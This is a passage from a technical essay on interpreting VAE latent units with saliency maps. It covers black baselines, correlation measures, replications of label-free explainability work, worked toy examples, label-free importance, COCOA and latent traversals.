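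Because a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, all six maps of a dSprites image can highlight only the same white shape. The maps cannot show differences in how the units respond to the background, even if those differences are large.

So the baseline guarantees part of the third visual problem, that several units highlight the same region. Units can still highlight different parts of the shape, but on dSprites the shape often covers only a few per cent of the image.

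The baseline also affects the correlation, because the calculation includes the black pixels. Suppose that a heart covers 150 of the 4,096 pixels, and that two units' scores inside it are uncorrelated, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Over the whole image, the correlation is 0.49, because both maps are zero at the other 3,946 pixels and tend to be positive in the heart. If one unit's scores average −1 instead, the correlation is −0.49. Both values come entirely from the contrast between the heart and the background.

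The size of this effect depends on how far the average score inside the shape is from zero, which by completeness depends on the encoder's output for a black image. If that output is extreme in two units, both units' average scores will be far from zero for most images, and their maps will be strongly correlated, positively or negatively. For a dSprites model, the output for a black image is essentially arbitrary, and it could also change with β. Part of the rise in correlation on dSprites might therefore come from the encoder's response to a black image rather than from a change in how the units respond to shapes.

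Entropy avoids this problem because it leaves out pixels where every unit scores zero. The correlation could also be restricted to white pixels, or the baselines could be drawn from the training images.

### Replications

Several teams have tried to reproduce the 2022 paper, Garcarz, Giorkatzi and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study*, among them. Langezaal and colleagues reran the experiment on single units with the original code, after fixing a few bugs, and trained five models per setting. (They give the number of latent units as six for MNIST and three for dSprites, the reverse of the original, which is probably a slip.) Unlike Crabbé and van der Schaar, they published the average correlation between maps for each setting:

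| β | MNIST, β-VAE | MNIST, TC-VAE | dSprites, β-VAE | dSprites, TC-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.304 | 0.267 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.238 | 0.283 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.019 | 0.370 | 0.403 |

Langezaal and colleagues conclude that the original claim holds, since the correlation does not fall as β rises. They also warn that their box plots look fairly different from the original ones, and that results within each setting vary so widely that drawing a specific conclusion may be unwise. When they asked the original authors about the difference, the authors replied that VAEs are extremely unstable and difficult to seed, so runs are likely to differ.

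The first row of the table gives a rough idea of this instability. The β-VAE and the TC-VAE have the same objective at β = 1, so the gap between their correlations on dSprites (0.304 and 0.267) should be due to chance. The TC-VAE's rise from 0.267 to 0.403 is much larger than that gap and looks real. The β-VAE's rise from 0.304 to 0.370 is less convincing, and the correlation first drops to 0.238 at β = 5. That drop could be noise, or the maps could be most distinct at the β where disentanglement is best. The experiment cannot test the second possibility without a disentanglement score.

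The models with the least correlated maps also changed in the replication, to the TC-VAE with β = 10 on MNIST and the β-VAE with β = 5 on dSprites. Langezaal and colleagues still found the maps hard to interpret. One MNIST unit had a moderate to strong response to one image and none to another image of the same digit. On dSprites, different units had similar maps for the same image. These visual findings are more convincing because they recurred in newly trained models with different settings. The dSprites model now had β = 5, so the problem is not limited to ordinary VAEs.

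The values in the MNIST columns are close to zero at every β, so a higher β can hardly lower them. These low values don't show that the MNIST units use separate pixels. The correlation formula keeps the signs of the scores, so positive and negative correlations can cancel. For example, if the correlations between three units are 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, their average is zero, even though all three units may have large scores on the same pen strokes.

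All six dSprites averages are well above zero, which is also puzzling. The sign of a latent unit is arbitrary, so two units' maps should be negatively correlated as often as positively, and the average over many models should be near zero. Something in the networks or the code probably treats the two signs differently, but neither Crabbé and van der Schaar nor Langezaal and colleagues discuss what it might be. Replications that reuse the original code would inherit any such problem.

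Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models”*, also started from the original code. They found the least correlated maps at the same model settings as in the original paper, and they saw all three visual problems again. Raising β did not make the maps much less correlated. They repeated the comparison with Integrated Gradients, but this is a weak check on the choice of method because Gradient SHAP with a single baseline and no noise approximates the same quantity. They tried other baselines only for the label-free score, so the effect of the black baseline on single-unit maps remains untested.

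Pariza and colleagues got a different result when they changed how the models were trained. They added a penalty on differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, which encourages smooth maps, and trained β-VAEs and TC-VAEs on MNIST with four strengths of this penalty. With the penalty, the maps became clearly less correlated as β rose. They conclude that the original claim does not extend to models trained this way, whose units are no longer hard to interpret.

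The first part of this conclusion is reasonable, at least for MNIST, but the second goes too far. In one of their TC-VAEs, the saliency map for unit 1 highlights the centre and upper part of an 8, and the map for unit 3 highlights the bottom. The maps make the two units easy to tell apart, but either could encode slant, stroke width, size or some mixture of them.

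## Why do units that encode different factors share pixels?

Disentanglement gives each factor its own unit, but units for different factors can still depend on the same pixels. Crabbé and van der Schaar offer this as the reason a higher β did not separate their maps. In their example, an encoder can work out both the position and the scale of a dSprites shape from its edges.

The training objective of a β-VAE or a TC-VAE depends on the encoder only through its outputs. Two encoders that return the same numbers for every training image do equally well, even if one uses only the outline of a shape and the other uses all of it. Training therefore doesn't reward units for using different pixels.

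### A bar on a line of ten pixels

A small example lets us check this by hand. Each image is a line of ten pixels that shows one white bar on a black background, and the images vary in two factors, the bar's centre and its length. Suppose the encoder finds the first white pixel, a, and the last white pixel, b, and has two units:

centre = (a + b) / 2

length = b − a + 1

Each unit tracks one factor exactly and is unaffected by the other, so the disentanglement is perfect. If the bar covers pixels 4 to 7, the centre unit is 5.5 and the length unit is 4.

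To draw the maps, we switch off one white pixel at a time and subtract each unit's new value from its old one. This method needs no calculus, but it is cruder than Gradient SHAP and its scores do not satisfy completeness. Without pixel 4, the bar covers pixels 5 to 7, so its centre is 6 and its length is 3. Pixel 4 contributes 5.5 − 6 = −0.5 to the centre and 4 − 3 = +1 to the length. Without pixel 7, the bar covers pixels 4 to 6, so pixel 7 contributes +0.5 to the centre and +1 to the length. Switching off pixel 5 or 6 leaves a hole in the bar but does not move its ends, so these pixels contribute nothing.

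| Pixel | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre unit | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Length unit | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Both maps highlight pixels 4 and 7 and nothing else.

Now suppose that the two units record a and b directly. This code is entangled, because moving the bar or stretching it around its centre changes both units. Yet the maps are completely separate, because only pixel 4 affects the unit for a and only pixel 7 affects the unit for b. In this example, the entangled model has the more separate maps, so a training penalty that pushed the maps apart would favour it.

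(Which code counts as entangled depends on how the images vary. In a data set that varied the two ends of the bar independently, a and b would themselves be the factors.)

### Maps without signs

Many saliency maps show only the size of each score, since a heat map in one colour is easier to read. Without signs, the centre unit's map is 0.5 at both ends of the bar and the length unit's map is 1 at both ends. One map is half the other, so their Pearson correlation is 1. With signs, the centre unit's scores are −0.5 and +0.5, which cancel, so the correlation is 0. Both correlations stay the same over a whole data set of such bars, because every bar of two or more pixels has the same scores at its ends.

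Another option is to set negative scores to zero, which Brocki and Chung mention as a way to find the pixels that raise a score most. The centre unit then keeps only pixel 7, and the correlation is 0.67. So the way scores are displayed can make two perfect units look identical, fairly similar or unrelated.

The result also holds for an encoder that averages the positions of the white pixels to find the centre and counts them to find the length. For every bar, it returns the same values as an encoder that reads only the ends. Switching off pixels 4 to 7 one at a time gives −0.5, −0.17, +0.17 and +0.5 for the centre, and +1 each time for the length. The correlation is still 0 for the signed values, and it is 0.84 for their absolute values.

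The signs also help a person tell the two units apart. The ends of the bar have opposite signs in the centre unit's map and the same sign in the length unit's map. This remains true if training reverses a unit's direction, because that flips the signs at both ends.

The pattern is fragile. For the dSprites position unit in the earlier examples, every pixel of a heart centred on column 20 had a negative score. Because the whole shape had the same sign, the map could easily be mistaken for that of a size unit.

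### Signs in the 2022 experiment

Crabbé and van der Schaar took a low Pearson correlation to mean that two units attend to distinct parts of the image. If the scores keep their signs, this does not follow:

| Units | Pixels highlighted in both maps | Correlation with signs | Correlation without signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre and length | 4 and 7 | 0 | 1 |
| First and last white pixel | None | 0.11 | −0.11 |

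The correlation between signed maps is slightly higher for the pair that shares no highlighted pixels than for the pair that shares all of them. If we take absolute values first, the pair that shares all its highlighted pixels has the higher correlation, as we would expect.

It therefore matters whether the 2022 code kept the signs. The Gradient SHAP formula in the paper's appendix produces signed scores, but the code may have taken absolute values before computing the correlation. Anyone with the source code could check by tracing the output of attribute_individual_dim() to the step that computes the correlation. The function appears in LFXAI's *Explanations* (2022), the index of the paper's software library.

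The MNIST experiment probably kept the signs of the units' scores. When Langezaal and colleagues reran the code, their average correlations on MNIST were all below 0.03, which would be hard to get without signs. Suppose that ink covers a fifth of an MNIST image, and that two units' scores on the ink are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The expected correlation between the two maps is 0 with signs but about 0.58 without them, because both maps are then positive on the ink and zero everywhere else.

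The dSprites results are harder to interpret because all their averages were clearly positive. Crabbé, in *Welcome to lfxai’s documentation!*, gives separate scripts for the two data sets, which could in principle treat signs differently.

If the dSprites experiment also kept the signs, shared edges explain less than the paper suggests. They account for the overlap visible in the maps. They also fit the high entropies, because the entropy measure uses absolute values. At either end of the ten-pixel bar, the centre unit has a third of the total score and the length unit has two thirds, which gives an entropy of 0.64, or 92 per cent of the maximum for two units. But the bar also shows that shared edges alone do not produce a positive correlation between signed maps, so something else would have to explain why the correlation on dSprites rose with β.

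The explanation works better if the dSprites experiment dropped the signs, because units that share edges would then have correlated maps however well the model had disentangled them. Better disentanglement could even raise the correlation, as it does in the bar example, where replacing the two end units with the centre and length units raises it from −0.11 to 1.

The argument holds in both cases because it is about what disentanglement requires and does not depend on the experiment. The cases differ in how much we can infer from a correlation. Pariza and colleagues, for instance, took the lower correlations in their smoothed models as a sign that units attended to different parts of the digit. The maps they printed are better evidence. In one example, unit 1 highlights the corners and end points of a 4, and unit 3 highlights its main vertical stroke.

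### Where the evidence for a factor lies

How much a map can reveal depends largely on how far a factor's effects extend across the image.

Some factors affect one small region, such as a hat, which changes the top of a portrait but not the chin. Brocki and Chung's concept maps highlighted hats and eyebrows, but the edges of the region were uncertain even for factors like these. For smiling, guided backpropagation highlighted the mouth and chin, while RectGrad highlighted the teeth and cheeks. In the photograph used for hats, the map also highlighted the person's teeth and parts of a racket, which Brocki and Chung attributed to their maps' tendency to overrepresent bright areas.

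Position, scale and rotation affect a whole object, or at least its whole outline. The dSprites maps for these factors overlap, and Langezaal and colleagues remark that the highlighted areas did not seem tied to a particular region for each unit. How much two maps overlap also depends on geometry. Moving an upright square sideways changes pixels along its left and right edges, and moving it up or down changes those along its top and bottom edges. Enlarging it changes pixels along all four. If an encoder relies on these edges, its two position units may have nearly separate maps, while the map of its scale unit overlaps with both. This pattern of overlap is unrelated to how well the model has disentangled the three factors.

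Lighting can affect every pixel. If a unit's value is the average brightness of the image, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel a score equal to its brightness divided by the number of pixels, so the map is a faint copy of the image. If the image is a face, someone who sees the map could reasonably conclude that the unit encodes facial features. A real encoder may not use every pixel. When the lighting changes across the whole image, a patch of forehead or background may be enough to estimate it, and the location of that patch does not help identify the factor.

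Colour can belong to any of these groups. In Shapes3D, a dataset of coloured 3D scenes, floor colour, wall colour and object colour are separate factors. A map might well distinguish a unit for floor colour from one for wall colour. It would help much less in distinguishing a unit for the object's colour from one for its shape or size, because the evidence for all three is on the object.

### When location identifies the factor

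A saliency map can show where the evidence for a unit's value lies, but not what about that region matters. A map that highlights the mouth could belong to a unit for smiling or lipstick, and one that highlights the top of the head could belong to a unit for hats, hair colour or baldness.

The location of the highlighted region is enough to identify the factor a unit encodes only if a single candidate factor affects that region. Checking this requires a list of candidate factors. CelebA's attribute labels provide one for faces, but an unlabeled data set doesn't come with one.

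The parts of the image also have to stay in place or be recognisable to a person wherever they appear. In CelebA photographs, facial features stay in roughly the same place because software aligned, scaled and cropped each face using landmarks such as the eyes. A highlighted patch near the bottom centre therefore usually covers the mouth. In dSprites, the shapes change position, so the same patch can contain a heart in one image and empty background in another.

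Correlations in the data can cause a factor's map to highlight pixels outside that factor's region. Brocki and Chung note that "heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick" often go together in CelebA and have intertwined latent representations. An encoder could partly infer lipstick from the eyes and cheeks, so a map for lipstick could correctly highlight pixels that contain no lipstick. Brocki and Chung add that attributes such as "attractive" and "young" may have no common visual features. A map can also miss a factor's region because the attribution method cannot highlight it, as happened with dark glasses in their work.

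Brocki and Chung's study of gene activity in a mouse's olfactory bulb comes closest to meeting all of these conditions. Each input was a grid showing one gene's activity across the same slice of tissue, so each grid cell always referred to the same place. They built a concept vector for each of three tissue layers by averaging the codes of 50 genes that resembled a gene known to be active in that layer. For the gene Itm2b, the map for the innermost of these layers highlighted the inner part of the slice, and the outer layers almost disappeared. The highlighted location was enough to identify the concept because each concept corresponded to a layer of the tissue.

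## How do the maps of single units combine into one score per pixel?

When several units' maps highlight the same pixels, we can add them into a single map for the whole code. To compute a score they call label-free importance, Crabbé and van der Schaar multiply each unit's map by the unit's value for the image, then sum over the units. Unlike the maps of single units, the sum stays the same if we rotate the axes of the latent space. But a unit whose value is zero adds nothing to the sum, even if many pixels affect it, and zero is an ordinary value for a unit in a VAE.

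### Label-free importance

The idea starts with classifiers, where a user normally picks one class, such as "cat", and explains only that class. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest weighting each class's map by that class's probability and adding the results. If "cat" has a probability of 0.99, the sum is nearly identical to the cat map. If "cat" and "dog" each have a probability of 0.5, their maps count equally.

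For an encoder, the units' values take the place of the probabilities. Let a_i(μ_j, x) be the attribution of pixel i for unit j. The label-free importance of pixel i is

b_i(x) = Σ_j μ_j(x) · a_i(μ_j, x)

Computed this way, the score requires a separate attribution run for every unit. There is a shortcut. For any image y, define

g_x(y) = Σ_j μ_j(x) · μ_j(y)

The function g_x(y) is the inner product of the codes for x and y. The values μ_j(x) are constants, and only y varies. Since g_x returns a single number, an attribution method can explain it the same way it explains a class score.

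The shortcut works for linear attribution methods, which give the function 3f + 2h a map equal to three times the map of f plus twice the map of h. The plain gradient is linear because derivatives are, and Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP are linear because they average derivatives. For any such method,

a_i(g_x, x) = Σ_j μ_j(x) · a_i(μ_j, x) = b_i(x)

One run on g_x therefore gives the weighted sum of all the unit maps. This saves little computation with six units, but one of the encoders that Crabbé and van der Schaar explain has 512. A single run does not give this sum for the attention maps of Liu and colleagues, because they end in a ReLU, which is not linear.

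Holding the first code fixed matters because, if both codes varied, the method would explain Σ_j μ_j(y)², the squared length of the code. The plain gradient of this function is exactly twice the label-free map, but Integrated Gradients would use different weights at every step of the path.

### Completeness and rotation

If the attribution method satisfies completeness, its scores for g_x sum to g_x(x) − g_x(x′), where x′ is the baseline. Written out, this is

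Σ_i b_i(x) = Σ_j μ_j(x)² − Σ_j μ_j(x) · μ_j(x′)

The first term is the squared norm of the code, and the second is a baseline term. On dSprites with a black baseline, the second term depends on the encoder's output for a black image, which is arbitrary, and it can make the total negative. If we instead average over baselines drawn from the training images, this term should be close to zero in a well-trained VAE, so the pixel scores sum to roughly the squared norm.

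To prove the second property, let R be an orthogonal transformation of the latent space. This includes any rotation, swapping two units, and flipping a unit's sign. Orthogonal transformations preserve inner products, so

(Rμ(x)) · (Rμ(y)) = μ(x) · μ(y)

for every y. The transformed encoder has exactly the same g_x as the original, and so the same label-free map.

This is useful whenever training does not determine the rotation of the latent space. It also makes the arbitrary signs of units irrelevant, because flipping a unit's direction reverses the signs of both its map and its value, and the two changes cancel in the product.

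The combined map depends on the scale of each unit. If we double a unit's values and have the decoder halve them, both the unit's map and its weight double, so its contribution is four times as large. In a VAE, however, the KL term keeps informative units on roughly the same scale. A collapsed unit has both a weak map and a small weight, so it adds almost nothing to the sum, whereas it could distort the average correlation in the 2022 experiment.

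### An example with three pixels

Take an image of three pixels, p₁, p₂ and p₃, all equal to 1, and a baseline in which all three are 0. The encoder has two units:

f₁ = p₁ + p₂

f₂ = p₂ − p₃

The code for this image is (2, 0). Both units are linear, so Integrated Gradients simply multiplies each pixel's coefficient by its value. This gives (1, 1, 0) for f₁ and (0, 1, −1) for f₂. The label-free map is

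2 · (1, 1, 0) + 0 · (0, 1, −1) = (2, 2, 0)

Its scores sum to 4, which is the squared norm of the code. (The baseline term is zero because the code for the baseline is (0, 0).)

Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees gives the new units (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both equal √2 (about 1.41) for this image.

| Unit | Value | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
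| f₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (f₁ − f₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 |

Both unit maps have changed, but multiplying each by 1.41 and adding them gives (2, 2, 0) again.

Pixel 3 has a score of zero in the combined map, even though f₂ depends on it. In the original units, f₂ has a weight of zero, so pixel 3 contributes nothing. In the rotated units, pixel 3 has scores of 0.71 and −0.71, which cancel. Someone who saw only the combined map would conclude that pixel 3 doesn't matter.

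We can check that conclusion by switching off one pixel at a time and seeing what happens to the code:

| Pixel switched off | New code | Distance moved | Fall in inner product | Fall in cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |

Switching off pixel 1 moves the code along the line from the origin to (2, 0), while switching off pixel 3 moves it the same distance at right angles to that line. The label-free score is an inner product with a fixed code, so it depends only on movement along the line. In a model with ten units, movement in the nine perpendicular directions therefore has no effect on the score.

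By contrast, cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both codes, so it registers changes of direction but not of length. It therefore gives pixel 1 a score of zero and pixel 3 a positive score. It also cannot be used with the plain gradient, because an image's similarity to itself is at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero.

### Zero does not mean "off"

Crabbé and van der Schaar defend the weights by arguing that an inactive neuron has a value of zero under common activation functions such as ReLU and sigmoid. They conclude that it makes sense for inactive neurons to contribute nothing and for more active neurons to contribute more.

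This argument is reasonable for a layer of ReLU neurons, but not for VAE units, because zero is the middle of their range. The position unit from the earlier examples computes zero from the shape's pixels, just as it computes any other value. The argument also doesn't apply to the MNIST autoencoder on which Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their score, whose latent layer, by their description, is linear and has no activation function.

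For the heart centred on column 20, the position unit's value and the sum of its attributions are both −1.2, so the unit contributes 1.44 to the total of the label-free map. If the heart moves towards the centre, this contribution shrinks with the square of the heart's distance from column 32, where it reaches zero.

A medium-sized heart in the middle of the image could have a value of zero for horizontal position, vertical position and scale. If the model encodes rotation with a sine-and-cosine pair, those two units cannot both be zero, so the label-free map of this heart would show rotation alone. The map of a heart in the corner would look different because the weights on the units differ, which someone could mistake for a change in how the encoder works.

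### Moving the origin

The zero point itself is a matter of convention. In the three-pixel example, replace f₂ with f₂ + 1 and let the decoder subtract the 1 again. The model reconstructs every image as before, and the map of each unit is unchanged, because adding a constant doesn't affect a gradient. But the code is now (2, 1), and the label-free map is

2 · (1, 1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1, −1) = (2, 3, −1)

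Pixel 3 has gone from irrelevant to a score of −1, although the encoder still uses it in the same way. An ordinary autoencoder has no KL term to fix the origin, so its label-free maps depend partly on where training happens to place it. In a VAE, the KL term pulls each unit's average towards zero, so a unit's weight measures how far the image is from the average in that unit. Whether a user wants this weighting depends on the task.

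Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, proposed COCOA, a score that makes the point of comparison explicit. They object that label-free importance can compare an image only with itself, and that it gives pixels credit for moving the code towards the image from any direction, including from regions of the latent space that correspond to no real image. In COCOA, the user chooses two sets of images, the corpus and the foil. The function to explain is the image's average similarity to the corpus minus its average similarity to the foil.

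If similarity is the inner product, the weight of each unit is its average over the corpus minus its average over the foil. Adding a constant to a unit changes both averages equally, so the constant cancels. Suppose the corpus is just the three-pixel image, with code (2, 0), and the foil's average code is (1, −1). The weights are (1, 1) and the map is (1, 2, −1), whether or not we add 1 to f₂. However, Lin and colleagues use cosine similarity in their main experiments, and the constant does not cancel there.

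A unit still gets zero weight if its average is the same in both sets, but now the user chooses the sets. On dSprites, we could use large shapes as the corpus and small shapes as the foil, with the same mix of positions and rotations in each. In a well-disentangled model, the scale unit would then have nearly all the weight. This is close to how Brocki and Chung build a concept vector, and it has the same drawback that the user must first pick out suitable images.

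Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on three image encoders, none of which was a VAE. In one test, they started from a blurred image and restored its pixels in order of their scores, while a classifier estimated the probability of the corpus's class. Higher average probabilities are better. These are the results for Integrated Gradients on X-rays labelled normal or abnormal:

| Function explained | Image from the corpus's class | Image from the other class |
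|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the image itself | 0.631 | 0.394 |
| The same, minus similarity to the foil | 0.690 | 0.354 |
| Similarity to the corpus | 0.653 | 0.609 |
| The same, minus similarity to the foil (COCOA) | 0.807 | 0.647 |
| Random scores | 0.624 | 0.406 |

The second column is a somewhat unfair comparison, because a score based on the image itself is computed without information about which class the test will measure. The first column is fairer. In that column, similarity to the image itself did barely better than random scores, although it did clearly better when Lin and colleagues blurred the highest-scored pixels instead of restoring them. COCOA also did better in most, but not all, of the other comparisons.

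### Tests of the combined score

To check label-free importance, Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the highest-scored inputs with the baseline and measured how far the code moved. They tested an MNIST autoencoder with four latent units, an autoencoder for heartbeat recordings, and an encoder for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In all three, the code moved further than when they replaced randomly chosen inputs, and Integrated Gradients did best.

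Random pixels are a weak control on MNIST because the baseline is black, so replacing a black pixel has no effect. If ink covers a fifth of the image, replacing a randomly chosen pixel has no effect four times out of five. Integrated Gradients with this baseline gives nonzero scores only to ink pixels, so it would beat the control even if it ranked those pixels at random. A better control would choose randomly among the ink pixels.

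On CIFAR-10, the baseline was a blurred copy of the image, so replacing almost any pixel had some effect. In one replication, Pariza and colleagues reproduced the advantage over random pixels on MNIST, heartbeats and Tiny ImageNet photographs, but not on CIFAR-10. In another, Langezaal and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP beat random pixels on CIFAR-10, but their curves had a different shape from the original ones.

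Crabbé and van der Schaar also removed the highest-scored pixels from MNIST and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The test loss was higher than when they removed random pixels. This suggests that the score finds some important pixels, but neither test examines the pixels that score near zero. The three-pixel example gives reason to doubt those scores, and replacing the pixels to see whether the code changes would test them directly.

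### Adding the maps without weights

Liu and colleagues suggest a simpler combination, the plain mean of all the attention maps. For finding defects in images, they use a different one. They add up the means of all the latent units,

s = Σ_j μ_j(x)

and draw one attention map for s. Before the final ReLU, this amounts to adding the unit maps with a weight of 1 each.

Giving every unit the same weight avoids the problem of zero values, and shifting the origin has no effect. But the result depends on the arbitrary signs of the units. In the three-pixel example, f₁ + f₂ = p₁ + 2p₂ − p₃, so the map is (1, 2, −1). If we reverse the sign of f₂, the sum becomes p₁ + p₃ and the map is (1, 0, 1). Pixel 2 drops from the highest score to zero, although the two encoders are equivalent. Averaging the unit maps after a ReLU also depends on the signs, giving (0.5, 1, 0) before the reversal and (0.5, 0.5,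 0.5) after it.

A combination that survives all these changes is the root of the summed squares:

r_i = √( Σ_j a_i(μ_j, x)² )

For the three pixels this gives 1, 1.41 and 1, the distances the code moved when we switched off each pixel. Rotating the latent space, reversing a unit or moving the origin doesn't change these scores, but they have no signs and don't satisfy completeness. We also have to compute a separate map for each unit, which takes little computation for a VAE with ten units.

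Liu and colleagues wanted a map for anomaly localisation, the task of marking the part of an image that makes it abnormal. They trained a VAE only on normal images and expected the code of an abnormal image to lie far from the standard normal distribution. The sum s is a poor measure of that distance, because a unit at +2 and another at −2 cancel. The squared norm of the code would be a more natural choice, and its plain gradient is twice the label-free map. So weighting units by their values suits this task rather well, although it is questionable as a general explanation. Liu and colleagues did not compare the sum with the squared norm.

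The attention maps nevertheless found many of the anomalies. With a model trained on handwritten 1s, the map highlighted the top bar of a 7. Another test used videos of a pedestrian walkway, where the anomalies included cars and bicycles. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The attention maps scored between 0.89 and 0.92, depending on the layer, compared with 0.86 for subtracting the VAE's reconstruction from the image.

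Their largest test used MVTec-AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of objects and textures, some with defects. With 32 latent units, their method had the best AUROC on most of the object categories, but its scores varied widely. It scored 0.98 on hazelnuts but 0.74 on capsules, where an ordinary autoencoder reached 0.94. A method can also have a high AUROC and still outline small defects poorly. On screws, theirs had the best AUROC, at 0.97, but the overlap between the marked area and the true defect was at best 0.17 of their combined area, against 0.34 for a competing autoencoder. The results date from 2019, and the competing methods came from the paper that introduced the data set, so they are little help in judging which methods are best today. The test also measured how well the maps find defects, and a map can do that without revealing what any unit encodes.

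### Units that interact in the decoder

So far, adding up units has been straightforward because the encoder computes each unit's value separately and the inner product adds them. But the decoder takes the units as inputs and can combine them in any way, so the effect of changing two units at once is not always the sum of their separate effects.

In the line of ten pixels with a white bar on pixels 4 to 7, a decoder might draw the bar from a centre unit and a length unit. Raising the centre by one moves the bar to pixels 5 to 8. Raising the length by two widens it by one pixel on each side, to pixels 3 to 8. Doing both gives a bar on pixels 4 to 9. Pixel 9 turns white only when both units change, so neither unit's separate effect includes it.

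Let g_i be the value of output pixel i. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave out:

I_i = g_i(both) − g_i(centre only) − g_i(length only) + g_i(neither)

For pixel 9 this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. We can divide the whole change between the two units using Shapley values. To compute them, we change the units one at a time and average each unit's effect over both orders. (The Shapley–Shubik method described earlier does the same with pixels.) Changing the centre first has no effect on pixel 9, and changing it second turns the pixel white, so the centre's share is ½. With two units, each unit's share is its separate effect plus half the interaction.

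| Pixel | Centre only | Length only | Both | Interaction | Centre's share | Length's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −½ | +½ |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −½ | +½ |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +½ | +½ |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +½ | +½ |

The shares always add up to the actual change, which is the decoder's counterpart to completeness. But they can hide how the units interact. Pixels 8 and 9 have identical shares, although either change alone turns pixel 8 white but both are required for pixel 9. Only the interaction distinguishes them, so it is worth showing as a separate map.

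Computing exact Shapley values requires an image for every combination of changed and unchanged units. That means 64 images for six units and 1,024 for ten, which are easy to generate. For 32 units it would be more than four billion, so we would have to sample some of the orders instead.

For small changes in a smooth decoder, interactions matter less. The interaction is then approximately

I_i ≈ δ_j · δ_k · ∂²g_i / ∂z_j∂z_k

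where δ_j and δ_k are the changes to the two units. Halving both changes halves the separate effects but cuts the interaction to a quarter. This is why we can add decoder maps based on derivatives for tiny changes, but not for changes large enough to see.

Some interactions come only from the sigmoid at the end of the decoder. Suppose the sigmoid's input for pixel 9 is 4(b − 8.5), where b is the last pixel of the bar. This input is −6 at first, −2 after either change and 2 after both, so the probability that the pixel is white rises from 0.002 to 0.12 after one change and to 0.88 after both. This is a strong interaction, but there is none before the sigmoid, where each change adds 4 and both together add 8. Measuring effects before the sigmoid therefore gives a better idea of whether the decoder really combines two units, though a real decoder may have interactions there as well.

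### Does adding the maps lose anything?

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude from their experiment with disentangled models that a weighted sum "does not sacrifice any interpretable information specific to each unit". They reason that the single-unit maps were hard to interpret anyway.

This is false as a literal claim about information. Completeness lets us recover the entire code from the six maps of a dSprites image, up to a constant for each unit, but the combined map has only one total. The position unit's map has a total of −1.2 for a heart at column 20 and +1.2 for a heart at column 44, but the unit adds 1.44 to the total of the label-free map in both cases.

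The word "interpretable" makes the claim harder to refute. A user who wants a unit's value can read it off the encoder without drawing a map, so the maps' totals are no reason to keep the maps separate. The pattern of scores across the pixels could be a reason. In the ten-pixel example, opposite signs at the two ends of the bar distinguish the centre unit from the length unit, and adding their maps mixes the two patterns. The claim is also less plausible for the smoothed models of Pariza and colleagues, whose maps were easier to tell apart.

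Crabbé and van der Schaar showed that people have trouble interpreting the maps a few images at a time. A classifier given thousands of images may find patterns that a person can't see in four. To test this on dSprites, we could train many models, use the known factors to label each unit, and train a classifier to predict the label from the unit's maps. We would first rescale the maps so that the classifier couldn't rely on their totals or strength. If it could then predict the factors for units in models it wasn't trained on, the separate maps would contain usable information that is lost when they are summed.

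## What does changing a unit show that a saliency map does not?

We can change a latent unit's value and look at the image the decoder produces. This shows how the image changes, for example that a heart slides to the right and keeps its size, whereas a saliency map scores pixels and shows only where the image would change. A person then has to name the change, although several research groups have tried to automate this step. Changing a unit tests only the decoder, so it does not show which pixels the encoder reads.

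### Latent traversals

The usual way to display such changes is a latent traversal:

1. Encode an image and take its mean representation.
2. Pick one unit and replace its value with a series of evenly spaced values, leaving the other units as they are. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, sweep from −3 to 3.
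3. Decode each of the resulting codes.
4. Arrange the images in a row, then do the same for the next unit.

If the unit tracks horizontal position, the heart moves across the picture from the first image in the row to the last. If the unit has collapsed, all the images look the same. A saliency map can hide the collapse, because the unit's faint map may look as vivid as any other once software rescales it to fill the colour range.

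Traversals became popular because they need no labels, baseline or attribution method, and most people find a row of images easier to interpret than a grid of scores. They also show large changes, whereas a decoder map highlights only the thin rim that changes when a heart moves by one column. If a heart of 150 pixels is 15 columns wide and moves by 20 columns, all of its pixels turn black and 150 others turn white.

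However, each row of a traversal starts from a single image, and a paper has room for only a few rows. If every printed row started from a heart, a unit that moves hearts but enlarges squares would seem to control only position. The effect of one unit may also depend on the values of the others, because units can interact in the decoder. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* that visual examples can mislead through cherry-picking or chance, particularly when the data have many attributes. They recommend using such examples only to supplement measurements.

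The name given to a unit also depends on who is looking. If an object grows a lot and turns a little across the row of images, one person may call the unit "size" and another "entangled".

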